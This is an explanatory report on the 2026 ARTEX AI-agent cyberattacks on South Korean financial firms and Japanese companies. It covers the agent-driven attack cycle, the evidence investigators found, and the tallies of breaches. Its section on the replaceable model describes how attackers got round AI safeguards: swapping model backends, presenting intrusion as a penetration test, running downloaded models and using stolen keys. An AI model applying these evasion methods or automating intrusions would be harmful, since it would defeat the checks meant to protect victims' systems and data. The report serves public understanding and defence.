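# The ARTEX cyberattacks on Japan and South Korea in 2026

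## What was reported in October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the Japanese security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported that attackers had run ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool for testing computer security, on a server from which they targeted about 20 Japanese companies. The firm's blog post was titled *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), or roughly "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent break-ins". Twelve days earlier the American security firm CrowdStrike had linked ARTEX to the theft of customer data from South Korean banks. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae inferred from both findings that Japanese companies were facing the same method of attack as the banks.

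The two reports belong to a longer run of disclosures:

- 30 September: The first breaches at South Korean financial firms came to light, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*.
- 6 October: South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and the police announced a team of 28 investigators.
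- 7 October: CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).
- 8 October: JPCERT/CC, Japan's incident coordination centre, issued an alert about the run of break-ins at Japanese organisations, *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026).
- 9 October: ARTEX's developer, who goes by the name Autumn-27, had stopped publishing the tool as open source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).
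- 14 October: GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, in a first post on the Japanese breaches, judged from forensic logs that they were probably the work of AI.
- 15 October: JPCERT/CC confirmed, in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), that attackers had used AI to scan for known weaknesses.
- 19 October: GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported that it had found ARTEX on an attack server.
- 23 October: JPCERT/CC added the misuse of AI penetration-testing platforms such as Cairn to its alert, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起*, and the security firm Trend Micro described three attack infrastructures aimed at Japan in *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), or "Not only ARTEX".
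- 29 October: CrowdStrike reported, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), that a China-linked group had used the tool for spying.
- 14 November: JPCERT/CC counted about 1,000 servers that it suspected of serving as bases for AI-driven attacks, a figure that appeared in The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

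These are publication dates, and the attacks came earlier. CrowdStrike placed the Korean campaign between late September and early October, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). In Japan the gap between attack and announcement may be much longer. Toshio Nawa, a security researcher, told the technology outlet ＠IT in *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) that a cluster of announcements from September onwards does not necessarily mean attacks surged in the same weeks. Some of the companies were announcing older break-ins that their investigations had only just uncovered, or adding to earlier announcements. A supplier breach, in which a break-in at one vendor exposes the data or services of its many clients, can also lead several companies to announce the same event. The order of the list therefore does not show whether the attackers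 targeted Korea before Japan.

JPCERT/CC, working with security firms abroad, began its investigation only in early October, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the November count of 1,000 servers. It was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most of them hosted AI platforms "such as" ARTEX, a description that includes other tools. They appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, which hold a system's settings. The count covers machines that look equipped for attacks, and the number of successful break-ins could be far smaller.

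### The basic terms

Autumn-27 said that ARTEX was for security testing. Companies pay for penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester has the owner's permission but takes much the same steps as a criminal would, looking at what the system exposes to the internet, finding a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended) and seeing how far it leads. Any good tool for testers is therefore also a good tool for criminals, whatever its maker intended.

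Testers and criminals both look for SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as though the text were a command.

Unlike older testing tools, ARTEX relies on AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A conventional scanner works through a fixed list of checks, whereas an agent can use the result of one check to decide what to try next. Lee (2026) explains in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that hackers once had to test defences by hand and work out how to exploit what they found.

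A tool such as ARTEX relies on a language model, called its model backend, to do its reasoning, and the two can come from different makers. Coker reports that in the Korean case the attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model, and that the attacker used two other models, one Chinese and one American, in separate sessions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. Some press coverage did not distinguish the tool from the model. On 20 October, ABC Color published a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE under the headline *Los ciberataques en Japón y Corea del Sur emplearon la misma IA* (2026), or "The cyberattacks in Japan and South Korea employed the same AI". GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had found that the attacks used the same tool, but two people can run the same tool on different models and without ever having met.

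An attack server, also called "infrastructure" or a "host", is a computer from which an attacker runs tools against targets. The target's records may preserve the server's IP address, the numerical label that other computers use to reach it. Anyone can rent a server abroad, so the address is poor evidence of where the attacker is. Smalley reports that by 6 October South Korean authorities had found 33 IP addresses behind the bank attacks and linked them to at least 12 countries, including Japan and the United States.

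The breached system's forensic log records the same event from the victim's side, and investigators use it to reconstruct what the intruder did. If the log shows thousands of requests arriving faster than a person could type them, an investigator may reasonably suspect automation, but the log does not usually contain the name of the program that sent them. To find that, someone has to look at the attack server, as GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae did between its posts of 14 and 19 October.

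Ransomware is software that locks a victim's systems or data until the victim pays. The Korean attacker sought money in a different way, and asked Anthropic's Claude model to help find groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in Korean personal data. A company notices locked systems the same day but may not discover for weeks that someone has copied its customer records, which is another reason to distrust the dates of announcements.

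CrowdStrike judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker behind the South Korean breaches speaks Chinese and is motivated by money. This judgement does not imply that the attacker works for the Chinese state. CrowdStrike also pointed to a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but could not confirm the connection, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

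### The investigators and their evidence

CrowdStrike, which sells security software and studies the groups that attack its customers, traced the attacks it was studying in the Korean case to one IP address. There it found a copy of ARTEX and a folder that the attacker had left open to the internet. A document in the folder led it to a second server, which held records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. This evidence is unusually direct because the investigators could read what the attacker had told the AI to do. However, it comes from one attacker's machines, and CrowdStrike stressed that the total number of victims remained unconfirmed.

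GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae is part of GMO Internet Group, a Japanese internet conglomerate. In a company presentation, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (2023) said it had trained the Defence Ministry's cyber defence department in offensive security and been thanked by the National Police Agency for technical help. Its evidence about the Japanese breaches came first from forensic logs and then from the attack server. The firm said its conclusion that the server's targets were almost all Japanese held only for what it had been able to observe. It inferred the link to the Korean case from CrowdStrike's published report.

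The firm also sells security services. The web page with the 19 October finding advertises penetration tests, attack monitoring, help after a breach and security tests for AI agents. Companies that fear AI attacks are likely to buy more of these services. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest. On 30 October, the day after its report on VAPOR PANDA, it announced that it was extending its threat-hunting service to cover AI. These interests don't make either firm's findings false, but an assessment from someone with nothing to sell would be useful.

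JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre, comes closest to filling that role. It collects incident reports, issues alerts and contacts organisations that it believes attackers are targeting. For a post on 15 October, its staff examined the contents of several attack servers and confirmed that attackers had used AI to scan for known weaknesses and to attack the interfaces through which apps exchange data with a company's systems. They also found that the attackers had targeted services for users outside Japan. The post did not mention ARTEX. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae named the tool four days later. JPCERT/CC named it in November, when its analyst Ken Sajo also warned that attackers were still at an early stage in their use of AI.

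It is hard to tell how independent these confirmations are. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae worked with outside bodies on its second post, and JPCERT/CC worked with several organisations on its post, but neither named its partners. If the two shared data, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started from different servers.

South Korea's police and financial regulators were running their own inquiries. As of 8 October, the police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible, according to the Korea Times reporter Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

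### Four questions

The October reports do not settle what ARTEX does, what the attackers took, whether the same people carried out the attacks, or how much difference AI made.

How to interpret the evidence depends on whether the tool merely speeds up a skilled person's work or does the work unaided. The breaches varied widely in size. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee's explainer. The information exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

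Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had identified as targets had already announced leaks in September or October, and it concluded that a single group was behind several of the breaches. But anyone could download ARTEX until October, so its use in both countries does not by itself link the Japanese attacks to the Korean ones. CrowdStrike's two reports describe different kinds of user, first a thief looking for buyers for bank customers' data and then VAPOR PANDA, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence firms and telecommunications providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

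The argument about AI began before anyone had found ARTEX in Japan. President Lee said on 6 October that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily. In the same week ＠IT asked Japanese specialists about AI's role, and they disagreed about what to emphasise. Takayuki Sugiura said AI agents had become better than the ordinary security engineer at breaking into systems. Sen Ueno thought that blaming AI for the damage in Japan drew attention away from the real cause, and Hiroshi Kawaguchi pointed out that the vulnerabilities and faulty settings had existed for months or years. These views are compatible, since an agent may well be better than most engineers at finding a vulnerability that the company should have fixed long before.

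## ARTEX and what it does

A user of ARTEX describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program's AI agents turn it into actions against a target. Autumn-27 published the program in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August. July is more likely, because the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) also gives that month, and the FBI found that attackers had been using the tool since at least August.

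Autumn-27 released ARTEX as open source, so anyone could read, copy, change and run the code for free. The FBI estimated that within ten weeks 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had given it a star, roughly a public bookmark. ARTEX's stated purpose was authorised testing, limited to the systems that an owner allows the tester to touch.

Security firms and newspapers accurately describe ARTEX as Chinese-developed. *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (Cox, 2026) notes that its author, Autumn-27, writes in Chinese, and Greig reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. This does not establish that the Chinese government was involved with the tool, or that whoever ran it against a given bank was Chinese. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, made much the same point to Lee in the first days of the Korean investigation,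 when he cautioned against blaming China on the basis of traces of a Chinese-language tool.

### The working cycle

According to Cisco Talos, an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, a "planner" agent breaks the objective into tasks, and "worker" agents carry out the tasks with security tools. The program keeps the results in a shared graph, a set of linked notes that might connect a company to one of its servers, the server to the software it runs, and the software to a suspected weakness. All the agents can use these notes, so workers can build on what others have found.

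ARTEX works in a cycle. At each step, the language model makes a choice, and ordinary software carries it out or records it.

| Step | What the language model decides | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the target | Which systems to look at | Scans them and lists what responds |
| Look for weaknesses | Which findings deserve a closer check | Runs the checks |
| Choose a line of attack | Which suspected weakness to try, and with which tool | Supplies the record of earlier findings |
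| Try it | What to send | Sends it and captures the reply |
| Read the result | Whether the attempt worked and, if not, why | Stores the result in the graph |
| Continue | What to do next, or whether to stop | Hands the next task to a worker |

Other tools divide the work similarly. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an open-source system in which one agent coordinates three specialists. One gathers information, another plans the attack and the third runs commands.

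Most of the items in the right-hand column are old. Talos noted that such frameworks rely on free scanners and other existing services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has concluded that they change the tempo of attacks but not the technique, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Attackers target the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and at more organisations at once.

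The new part is in the middle column. If a retailer hires a tester, the survey might find the main online shop and an old supplier page that everyone at the company has forgotten. A conventional scanner would list both, and a person would have to work out which matters. A language model can read the text on the supplier page, infer that the software behind it is out of date, and move that page to the top of the list. If the first attempt fails, the model receives the error message and can change the attempt and send it again within seconds.

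Investigators look for this behaviour when they try to tell agents from people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an AI agent. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. The FBI uses the term because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The use of credentials probably contributes most to the damage. People often overlook a password in thousands of lines of scan results, but an agent that reads every line can try it elsewhere immediately.

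ARTEX's speed makes it easier to notice, because it produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, while a careful human intruder would try a few things quietly over several days. The FBI warned that this traffic may well set off alarms but that defenders have little time to act on them, because some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

ARTEX does not include the software that intruders use to keep control of a machine once they are in, although some descriptions suggest that it does. Operators can connect such software themselves, and Talos found several programs of this kind on servers that also ran ARTEX. How far an intrusion goes therefore depends partly on the operator's other tools.

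### The replaceable model

ARTEX cannot choose anything without a language model, but it works with many, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. No single company that makes these models can therefore disable it.

If an AI company closes an attacker's account or trains its model to refuse requests that look like hacking, the attacker can connect a different model. The attacker in the Korean case was already using three. It is also hard to train a model to refuse only malicious requests, because a thief and a paid tester may send the same request, and the model has only the user's word that the system's owner has agreed. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. It attributed their popularity to capability, low cost and a lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the job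 as a penetration test.

Attackers can get round a ban in two other ways. Some companies release models for anyone to download, and someone who runs one on their own computer has no account to close. Lim told Lee that some Chinese models have fairly weak safeguards and that people anywhere can modify them for malicious ends. Other attackers steal access to AI services. Greig reported that Amazon, which investigated several groups that used ARTEX, described an operation in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to cover the computing costs of searching for more keys. When an AI company shuts down a stolen key, the customer who owned it loses service and the thief switches to another key.

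Each AI company can still see what users ask of the models it hosts, and can cut off attackers it catches. If the makers of the cheapest permissive models tightened their guardrails, attackers would have to pay more or use worse models. Several companies in at least two countries would have to act, and the change would not affect copies of models that people have already downloaded.

### Three grades of AI involvement

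Reports on the 2026 breaches use "AI attack" for quite different things. It helps to separate three grades:

- **AI-assisted:** a person asks an AI for help and carries out the attack themselves.
- **AI-driven:** an AI agent runs the steps under a person's direction.
- **Autonomous:** an AI agent attacks without any person's direction, so that it also picks the target and the goal.

One attacker can fall under more than one grade. The Korean attacker used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services, which makes that part of the campaign AI-driven. The same person also asked Claude for help finding buyers, which counts as AI-assisted.

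Many writers use "autonomous" more loosely. The FBI used the word in the title of its November alert, yet in the same document it described ARTEX as needing "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". Setting the objective is a form of direction, and arguably the most important one. The tool in Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), an open-source agent that grew out of academic research, also needs a person to choose the target before it works through its stages without human involvement.

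The best candidate for an autonomous attack with ARTEX is probably the compromise of ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft attributed it to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas a provider keeps for each customer. A person could hardly have supervised every attempt, but The Hacker News reported that humans had chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented so far, including this one.

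The Japanese evidence is less direct, but it also suggests that people made the strategic decisions. Daiki Fukumori, who heads a cybercrime centre at GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, thought that experienced attackers had studied the gaps in their targets' defences and then used AI to exploit them. 梅林 (2026) reports his view in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*, an article for the Japanese outlet ITmedia.

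The evidence therefore supports the middle grade, AI-driven, for the known ARTEX attacks. It is much less clear how closely the operators watched them. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that such operations now run with minimal human intervention, but investigators can't tell from a victim's forensic log whether an operator was watching. The Korean case is easier to grade because CrowdStrike found records of the attacker's own sessions.

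The grade is also a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. Talos has already seen frameworks automate the whole chain of an attack, and considers it highly likely that future ones will steal data and launch ransomware without help. Such an attack would still be graded AI-driven if a person had named the victim, however much harm it did.

### The withdrawal

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean breaches, Autumn-27 announced on GitHub that ARTEX would become closed source, so its code would no longer be public. The Straits Times reported that there would be no further public versions or maintenance support. The developer opposed illegal use of the software and accepted no responsibility for it, but did not explicitly mention the banks. According to Cox, the developer also denied any association with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely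 counter to my original intent". The GitHub page with the code disappeared the same day.

A developer who closes a tool's source can keep future versions private but can't recall the old ones. GitHub users routinely make "forks", copies that they control and can go on developing, and several forks of ARTEX remained available after the original was gone. The FBI said attackers could also still get the tool through archived copies, localised variants and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. In *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) reported that several people were still distributing it on GitHub in late November, and asked them why.

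The number of visible ARTEX installations rose steeply after the withdrawal. An analysis of web-crawl data found 8,427 ARTEX control pages up to 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the code came down, though researchers and legitimate testers run some of the pages. The withdrawal did not stop the spread, but it may have slowed it. Weeks of news coverage were sending people to look for ARTEX, and more of them might have found it if the original page had stayed up.

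Withdrawing a tool can make it slowly worse. Without its author, ARTEX will get no fixes or improvements unless the owners of the forks supply them. New users also have to trust a stranger's copy, which may contain hidden malicious code. The Chinese security company ThreatBook gave its users a similar warning when it withdrew a comparable tool, CyberStrikeAI, in November, about two months after buying it. Attackers had abused that tool as well, despite a notice telling users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. By the time of the withdrawal, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, some of which stayed online after the original was gone, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026).

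Legitimate testers also lose updates and support, and they have more reason than criminals to worry about running questionable code inside a client's network.

### Whether to publish such tools

The case for publishing is that defenders need to find their own weaknesses before somebody else does, and AI agents have become good at finding them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, researchers tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS (unrelated to ARTEX), came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten humans. It found nine genuine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. A free tool that performed that well would be very useful to a small company or local hospital that can't afford a team of testers.

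Publication also lets defenders study how a tool behaves and learn to recognise it. A developer who withholds a tool may achieve little, because attackers have alternatives. CISA names five frameworks of this type, including ARTEX.

However, criminals took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, and they can use such a tool faster than defenders can. A company that runs ARTEX on its own systems has to fix the problems it finds, which may mean persuading a supplier to rewrite old software. An attacker needs only one of those problems and can exploit it the same day. Italy's national incident response team warned in November that agents of this kind let even loosely organised attackers reach a scale and effectiveness that used to require skilled operators.

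The ARTEMIS experiment also gives the critics some support. Most of the existing AI agents in the comparison did worse than most of the professionals, which suggests that the software around a language model adds a good deal to the model's abilities. If so, a developer who publishes a good framework lets attackers do more with the models they already had, as well as making those models easier to use.

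The argument that attackers would otherwise use somebody else's tool is weaker than it looks, because if every developer reasons this way, there will always be another tool. Still, removing ARTEX alone would not have protected the banks from an attacker willing to switch tools, and nobody has shown how much worse off such an attacker would have been.

The ARTEMIS result is a good reason for defenders to have these tools, but they could have them without anonymous public downloads. A developer could first offer a tool to testers whose identity and clients it had checked, then publish the code later if the risk seemed acceptable. Publishing first and restricting access later doesn't work, as both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI show. Vetting would cost money and exclude some of the small organisations that stand to gain most. Charging a fee can't replace vetting, because criminals can pay it too.

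## The breaches at South Korean banks

Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest commercial banks, disclosed on 1 October 2026 that an intruder had obtained personal information on about 25,000 customers (The Korea Herald, *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank*, 2026). By the following evening, four more institutions had reported breaches. *해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려⋯최대 4만여명 개인정보 유출* ("Hacked one after another, with data on up to 40,000 people leaked"; 이, 2026) gives details of each.

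| Institution | People affected, as of 2 October | System the intruder reached | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | About 25,000 customers | Quick-inquiry service for loan brokers | Names, phone numbers, annual incomes, loan limits, identity-linking codes |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 customers | Mobile work system for staff | Names, phone numbers, addresses, encrypted resident registration numbers |
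| Hana Bank | 89 customers | Sales-support system | Names, resident registration numbers, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, employers |
| BNK Busan Bank | 11 outsourced developers | Staff systems, including one for mobile sales support | Names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 customers (the bank's estimate) | Not specified | Names, phone numbers, dates of birth |

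Yegaram and Shinhan account for more than 99% of the people in the table, but the largest breaches did not necessarily do the most harm to each person. The intruder at Yegaram got little more than a contact list, whereas the data on the 89 affected Hana customers included their resident registration numbers, the national identity numbers that Koreans normally keep for life.

Early figures can also be badly wrong. KB Kookmin's count of 119 people had risen to 2,210 by 28 October, after a detailed review with the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms. Jun (2026) reports in *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* that the new total included 1,631 customers and 460 employees. Those two groups add up to 2,091, exactly 119 fewer than the total, so they are probably the people the review added.

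Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempted attacks but found no leaks. When Woori learned of the breaches at Shinhan and KB Kookmin, it blocked the suspect IP addresses and searched its records for earlier visits from them. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a blocked attack, as KB Kookmin's revision shows. Still, neither bank was among the eight with confirmed leaks that 김 (2026) listed on 7 December in *산업은행 해킹 피해 공식 확인···개인신용정보 13개 항목 유출*, so their reports of no leaks still stood after two months.

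### The later victims

The breaches soon reached other kinds of firm. By 14 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the main financial regulator, had counted 16 victims, which Park (2026) named in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Only four were ordinary banks. The others included four savings banks, the finance companies Hyundai Capital and KDB Capital, two online investment firms, two cryptocurrency businesses and the national federation of community credit cooperatives.

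On 28 October the brokerage Daishin Securities announced that a breach had compromised information on 38,490 customers. It had first noticed suspicious access to a server that helped customers open investment accounts online on 17 October. To confirm the leak, investigators had to review more than 60,000 signals that the attackers had disguised as legitimate requests, which helps explain the 11-day delay. Also on 28 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb reported a leak of employee data from its internal mobile system. It was still checking whether customer data had leaked too.

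The state-owned Korea Development Bank was also breached. It confirmed on 3 December that someone had taken data on about 200 customers through its retirement-pension and banking systems, according to *산업은행 해킹 피해 200여명 정보유출⋯계좌·주민번호까지 털렸다* (이, 2026). The data included 13 types of information, among them resident registration numbers, account numbers and pension contract numbers.

### The way in

Most of the intruders whose route is known got in through support systems, which are outside the core ledger where a bank records each customer's balance.

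Shinhan's quick-inquiry service was for loan brokers, who find borrowers for a bank without being its employees. With such a service, a broker can enter a customer's details and see roughly how much the bank would lend. The service has to accept connections from outside the bank and draw on customer data. This probably explains the odd mixture of data that Shinhan lost, since brokers need to see incomes and loan limits. Mobile systems for staff pose a similar problem. An employee visiting a customer needs to reach the bank's records from a phone, and an outsider who gets through or around the login can reach them too.

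Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Lee that banks' supporting networks have weaker security than their core networks. He thought the attackers got only some of the information because they broke in through the supporting networks. The bank breaches were small by Korean standards. A breach at the retailer Coupang in 2025 affected 33 million users, and one at the streaming service Tving in June 2026 affected nearly 40 million.

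A bank might protect a broker's inquiry service less well than its core ledger partly because testers focus on the systems where a failure would hurt most. A fault in the ledger could stop payments or change balances, while a fault in the inquiry service might only annoy some brokers. That ranking makes sense for keeping the bank running, but it is wrong for protecting data, where the risk depends on how many customer records a system can fetch. A minor system with access to a large database therefore deserves a thorough test.

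The testing rules also left gaps. Financial firms already had to have an outside body check their systems for vulnerabilities at least once a year. On 5 November, the FSC announced that it would make them include every external access point connected, directly or indirectly, with electronic transactions, which suggests that the yearly checks had not covered them all. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026) reports that recent breaches had mostly occurred in places such as login systems, interfaces for sales and administration, and development, test and temporary systems. The FSC gave firms until 30 November to check the access points of systems on their own inventories, and until 31 December to check systems missing from them. The second deadline implies that some firms were running systems they had not listed, which they would not have scheduled for testing.

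Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, made a similar point more cautiously. In an interview for Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, he said that if firms had tested only the central banking system, they had left employee systems and data interfaces exposed. He did not claim to know what each bank had tested.

A review of 555 financial firms up to 8 October found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing security updates and weak login controls on external systems. But Park reports that these problems were relatively widespread among electronic payment providers and online lenders. The review therefore provides little evidence about how carefully Shinhan or Hana tested their support systems.

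### What the attackers did not take

The attackers did not empty bank accounts. Regulators had found no leaked account or card numbers by 14 October, and Hwang judged that the attackers had not gone through the banks' core systems.

The first of these reassurances held for only a few weeks. By 5 November, the data leaked most often included account numbers, customers' names, resident registration numbers and information about employees. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) summarised the same briefing but stated that the leaked records did not include names, national identification numbers or account numbers that could enable illegal transactions. The account in which these details did leak is much more plausible, because Hana had already disclosed the loss of resident registration numbers, and Daishin the loss of encrypted account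 numbers. Regulators had still found no leak of account passwords, and the English summary may have garbled that finding.

Some attackers did steal money from small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment companies and online lenders, which reported losing about 1 billion won ($745,000) by early November. The thieves took it mainly from accounts in which a firm pools its customers' money, such as hot wallets, which keep cryptocurrency on systems connected to the internet. The FSC understood that no individual customer had yet lost money as a result.

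The Korea Development Bank reported a data leak but did not report any loss of money. The breach involved a "banking system", which sounds more central to a bank's operations than a broker's portal, but someone who can read customer details in such a system can't necessarily change a balance.

The more likely danger for customers is fraud. A caller who knows someone's name, phone number, income and loan limit can make a convincing fake loan offer. Karen Wu, an analyst at the credit-rating agency Fitch, warned of fraudulent messages that draw on the stolen data, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026). 이한얼 (2026) reported in *금융권·공공기관 해킹 피해 속출* that, as of 15 November, nobody had confirmed any losses from such fraud as a result of the leaks. This is only mildly reassuring, because scam victims rarely know where the caller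 got their number, and stolen data remains useful for years.

### Why the totals disagree

The published totals rose quickly, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | 7 firms; 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records | Financial firms with confirmed leaks |
| 9 October | At least 9 banks | Banks that had disclosed an attack or that local media had named as targets |
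| 14 October | 16 firms; about 100,000 records | Financial firms that the FSC counted as victims |
| 28 October | 20 firms | Financial firms publicly identified as victims |
| 5 November | 37 firms, 40 incidents; about 473,000 records | Breaches that financial firms reported from 30 September to 3 November |
| 7 December | At least 8 banks | Banks with confirmed leaks of customer data since late September |

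The figure of nine banks on 9 October comes from a Reuters dispatch that Claims Journal published as *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), and it includes banks that attackers had only targeted. The figures of seven and 16 include savings banks and finance companies, so seven, nine and 16 are not successive values of one count. On 5 November the FSC's count still included only four banks. A month later, 김 counted eight: the four in the table of early victims plus Sh Suhyup, Jeonbuk, Jeju and the Korea Development Bank. 김 describes all eight as having leaked customer data, although the first reports about BNK Busan mentioned only developers.

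The number of people affected is even less certain. On 4 October, 예 (2026), in *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출*, reported leaks affecting 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records. These add up to about 68,000, and two days later Smalley cited a report of at least 68,000 people, which probably counts the corporate records as people. Reports of the next total also differed in what they counted, with Park giving about 100,000 records and Moon roughly 100,000 people. The number of people may be lower than the number of records, because one person can appear in several, especially a customer of more than one breached firm.

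The latest full official count, from 5 November, is 473,000 records, up from 100,000 three weeks earlier. The rise has at least two causes. Attackers hit more firms, such as Daishin, and some firms, such as KB Kookmin, learned more about breaches they had already reported. The official total doesn't separate the two, so it can't be used to measure how fast the attacks themselves were spreading. The latest figures for the named cases, Daishin and the five institutions in the first table, add up to about 106,000 records, less than a quarter of the total.

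Later disclosures made the victims even harder to count. On 9 November someone gained abnormal access to a system at the Financial Security Institute, which helps financial firms assess their own security, and probably took about 130 files belonging to 48 firms whose own systems had not been broken into. A breach at Metaem, a company that runs customer-service desks for others, similarly exposed account numbers and resident registration numbers of customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinone. Such a case adds one victim to the total if break-ins are counted, but could add dozens if the count includes every firm whose data leaked.

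The early bank attacks came from 33 IP addresses, but one attacker can use many addresses, so this figure does not show how many attackers there were. The figure of 28 in the same day's news referred to police investigators, not to an earlier count of addresses.

### Which breaches involved ARTEX

None of these totals is a count of ARTEX attacks. By 6 October officials believed that attackers had used the tool against the banks, and CrowdStrike found strong evidence of this on the attacker's servers. As of 14 October, however, regulators had not formally tied any of the 16 firms' breaches to ARTEX, including those at the large banks. They were still investigating whether the breaches were connected, whether one attacker was responsible and whether the attackers had used AI, according to *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026).

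The link is weaker for the firms that came forward later. Jun describes the attacks on Daishin, Bithumb and Mirae Asset as suspected of being AI-assisted, but the authorities had not established who carried them out or how. There were also possible signs of North Korean involvement. On 21 October regulators detected more than 4.4 million attempts to scan financial systems, mostly from address ranges classified as North Korean. An official at the Financial Security Institute cautioned against inferring an attacker's nationality from such addresses. Scanning a system also does not mean breaking into it, and Daishin had noticed its intruder four days earlier. In 이's account of the Korea Development Bank breach, neither the bank nor the FSS attributes it to AI.

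Some of the breaches would probably have happened without ARTEX. South Korea recorded 1,236 cyber incidents across all industries in the first half of 2026, before the tool's release. A count of every breach at a financial firm after 30 September will therefore include some that had nothing to do with ARTEX. Firms were also searching their records more closely than usual that autumn, and would have found intrusions they might otherwise have missed.

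### The two churches

Two of Seoul's largest Protestant churches, Yoido Full Gospel Church and SaRang Church, were investigating suspected intrusions in the same weeks. Yoido said one dataset held personal information associated with about 850,000 members (Antoniuk, 2026, *Hackers target two South Korean megachurches, potentially exposing congregant data*). The file, a log of changes to membership details, included 2,629 changes to resident registration numbers and 7,202 changes of address (Kim, 2026, *Suspected cyberattack hits Seoul's megachurch*). SaRang did not disclose how many people its case might affect.

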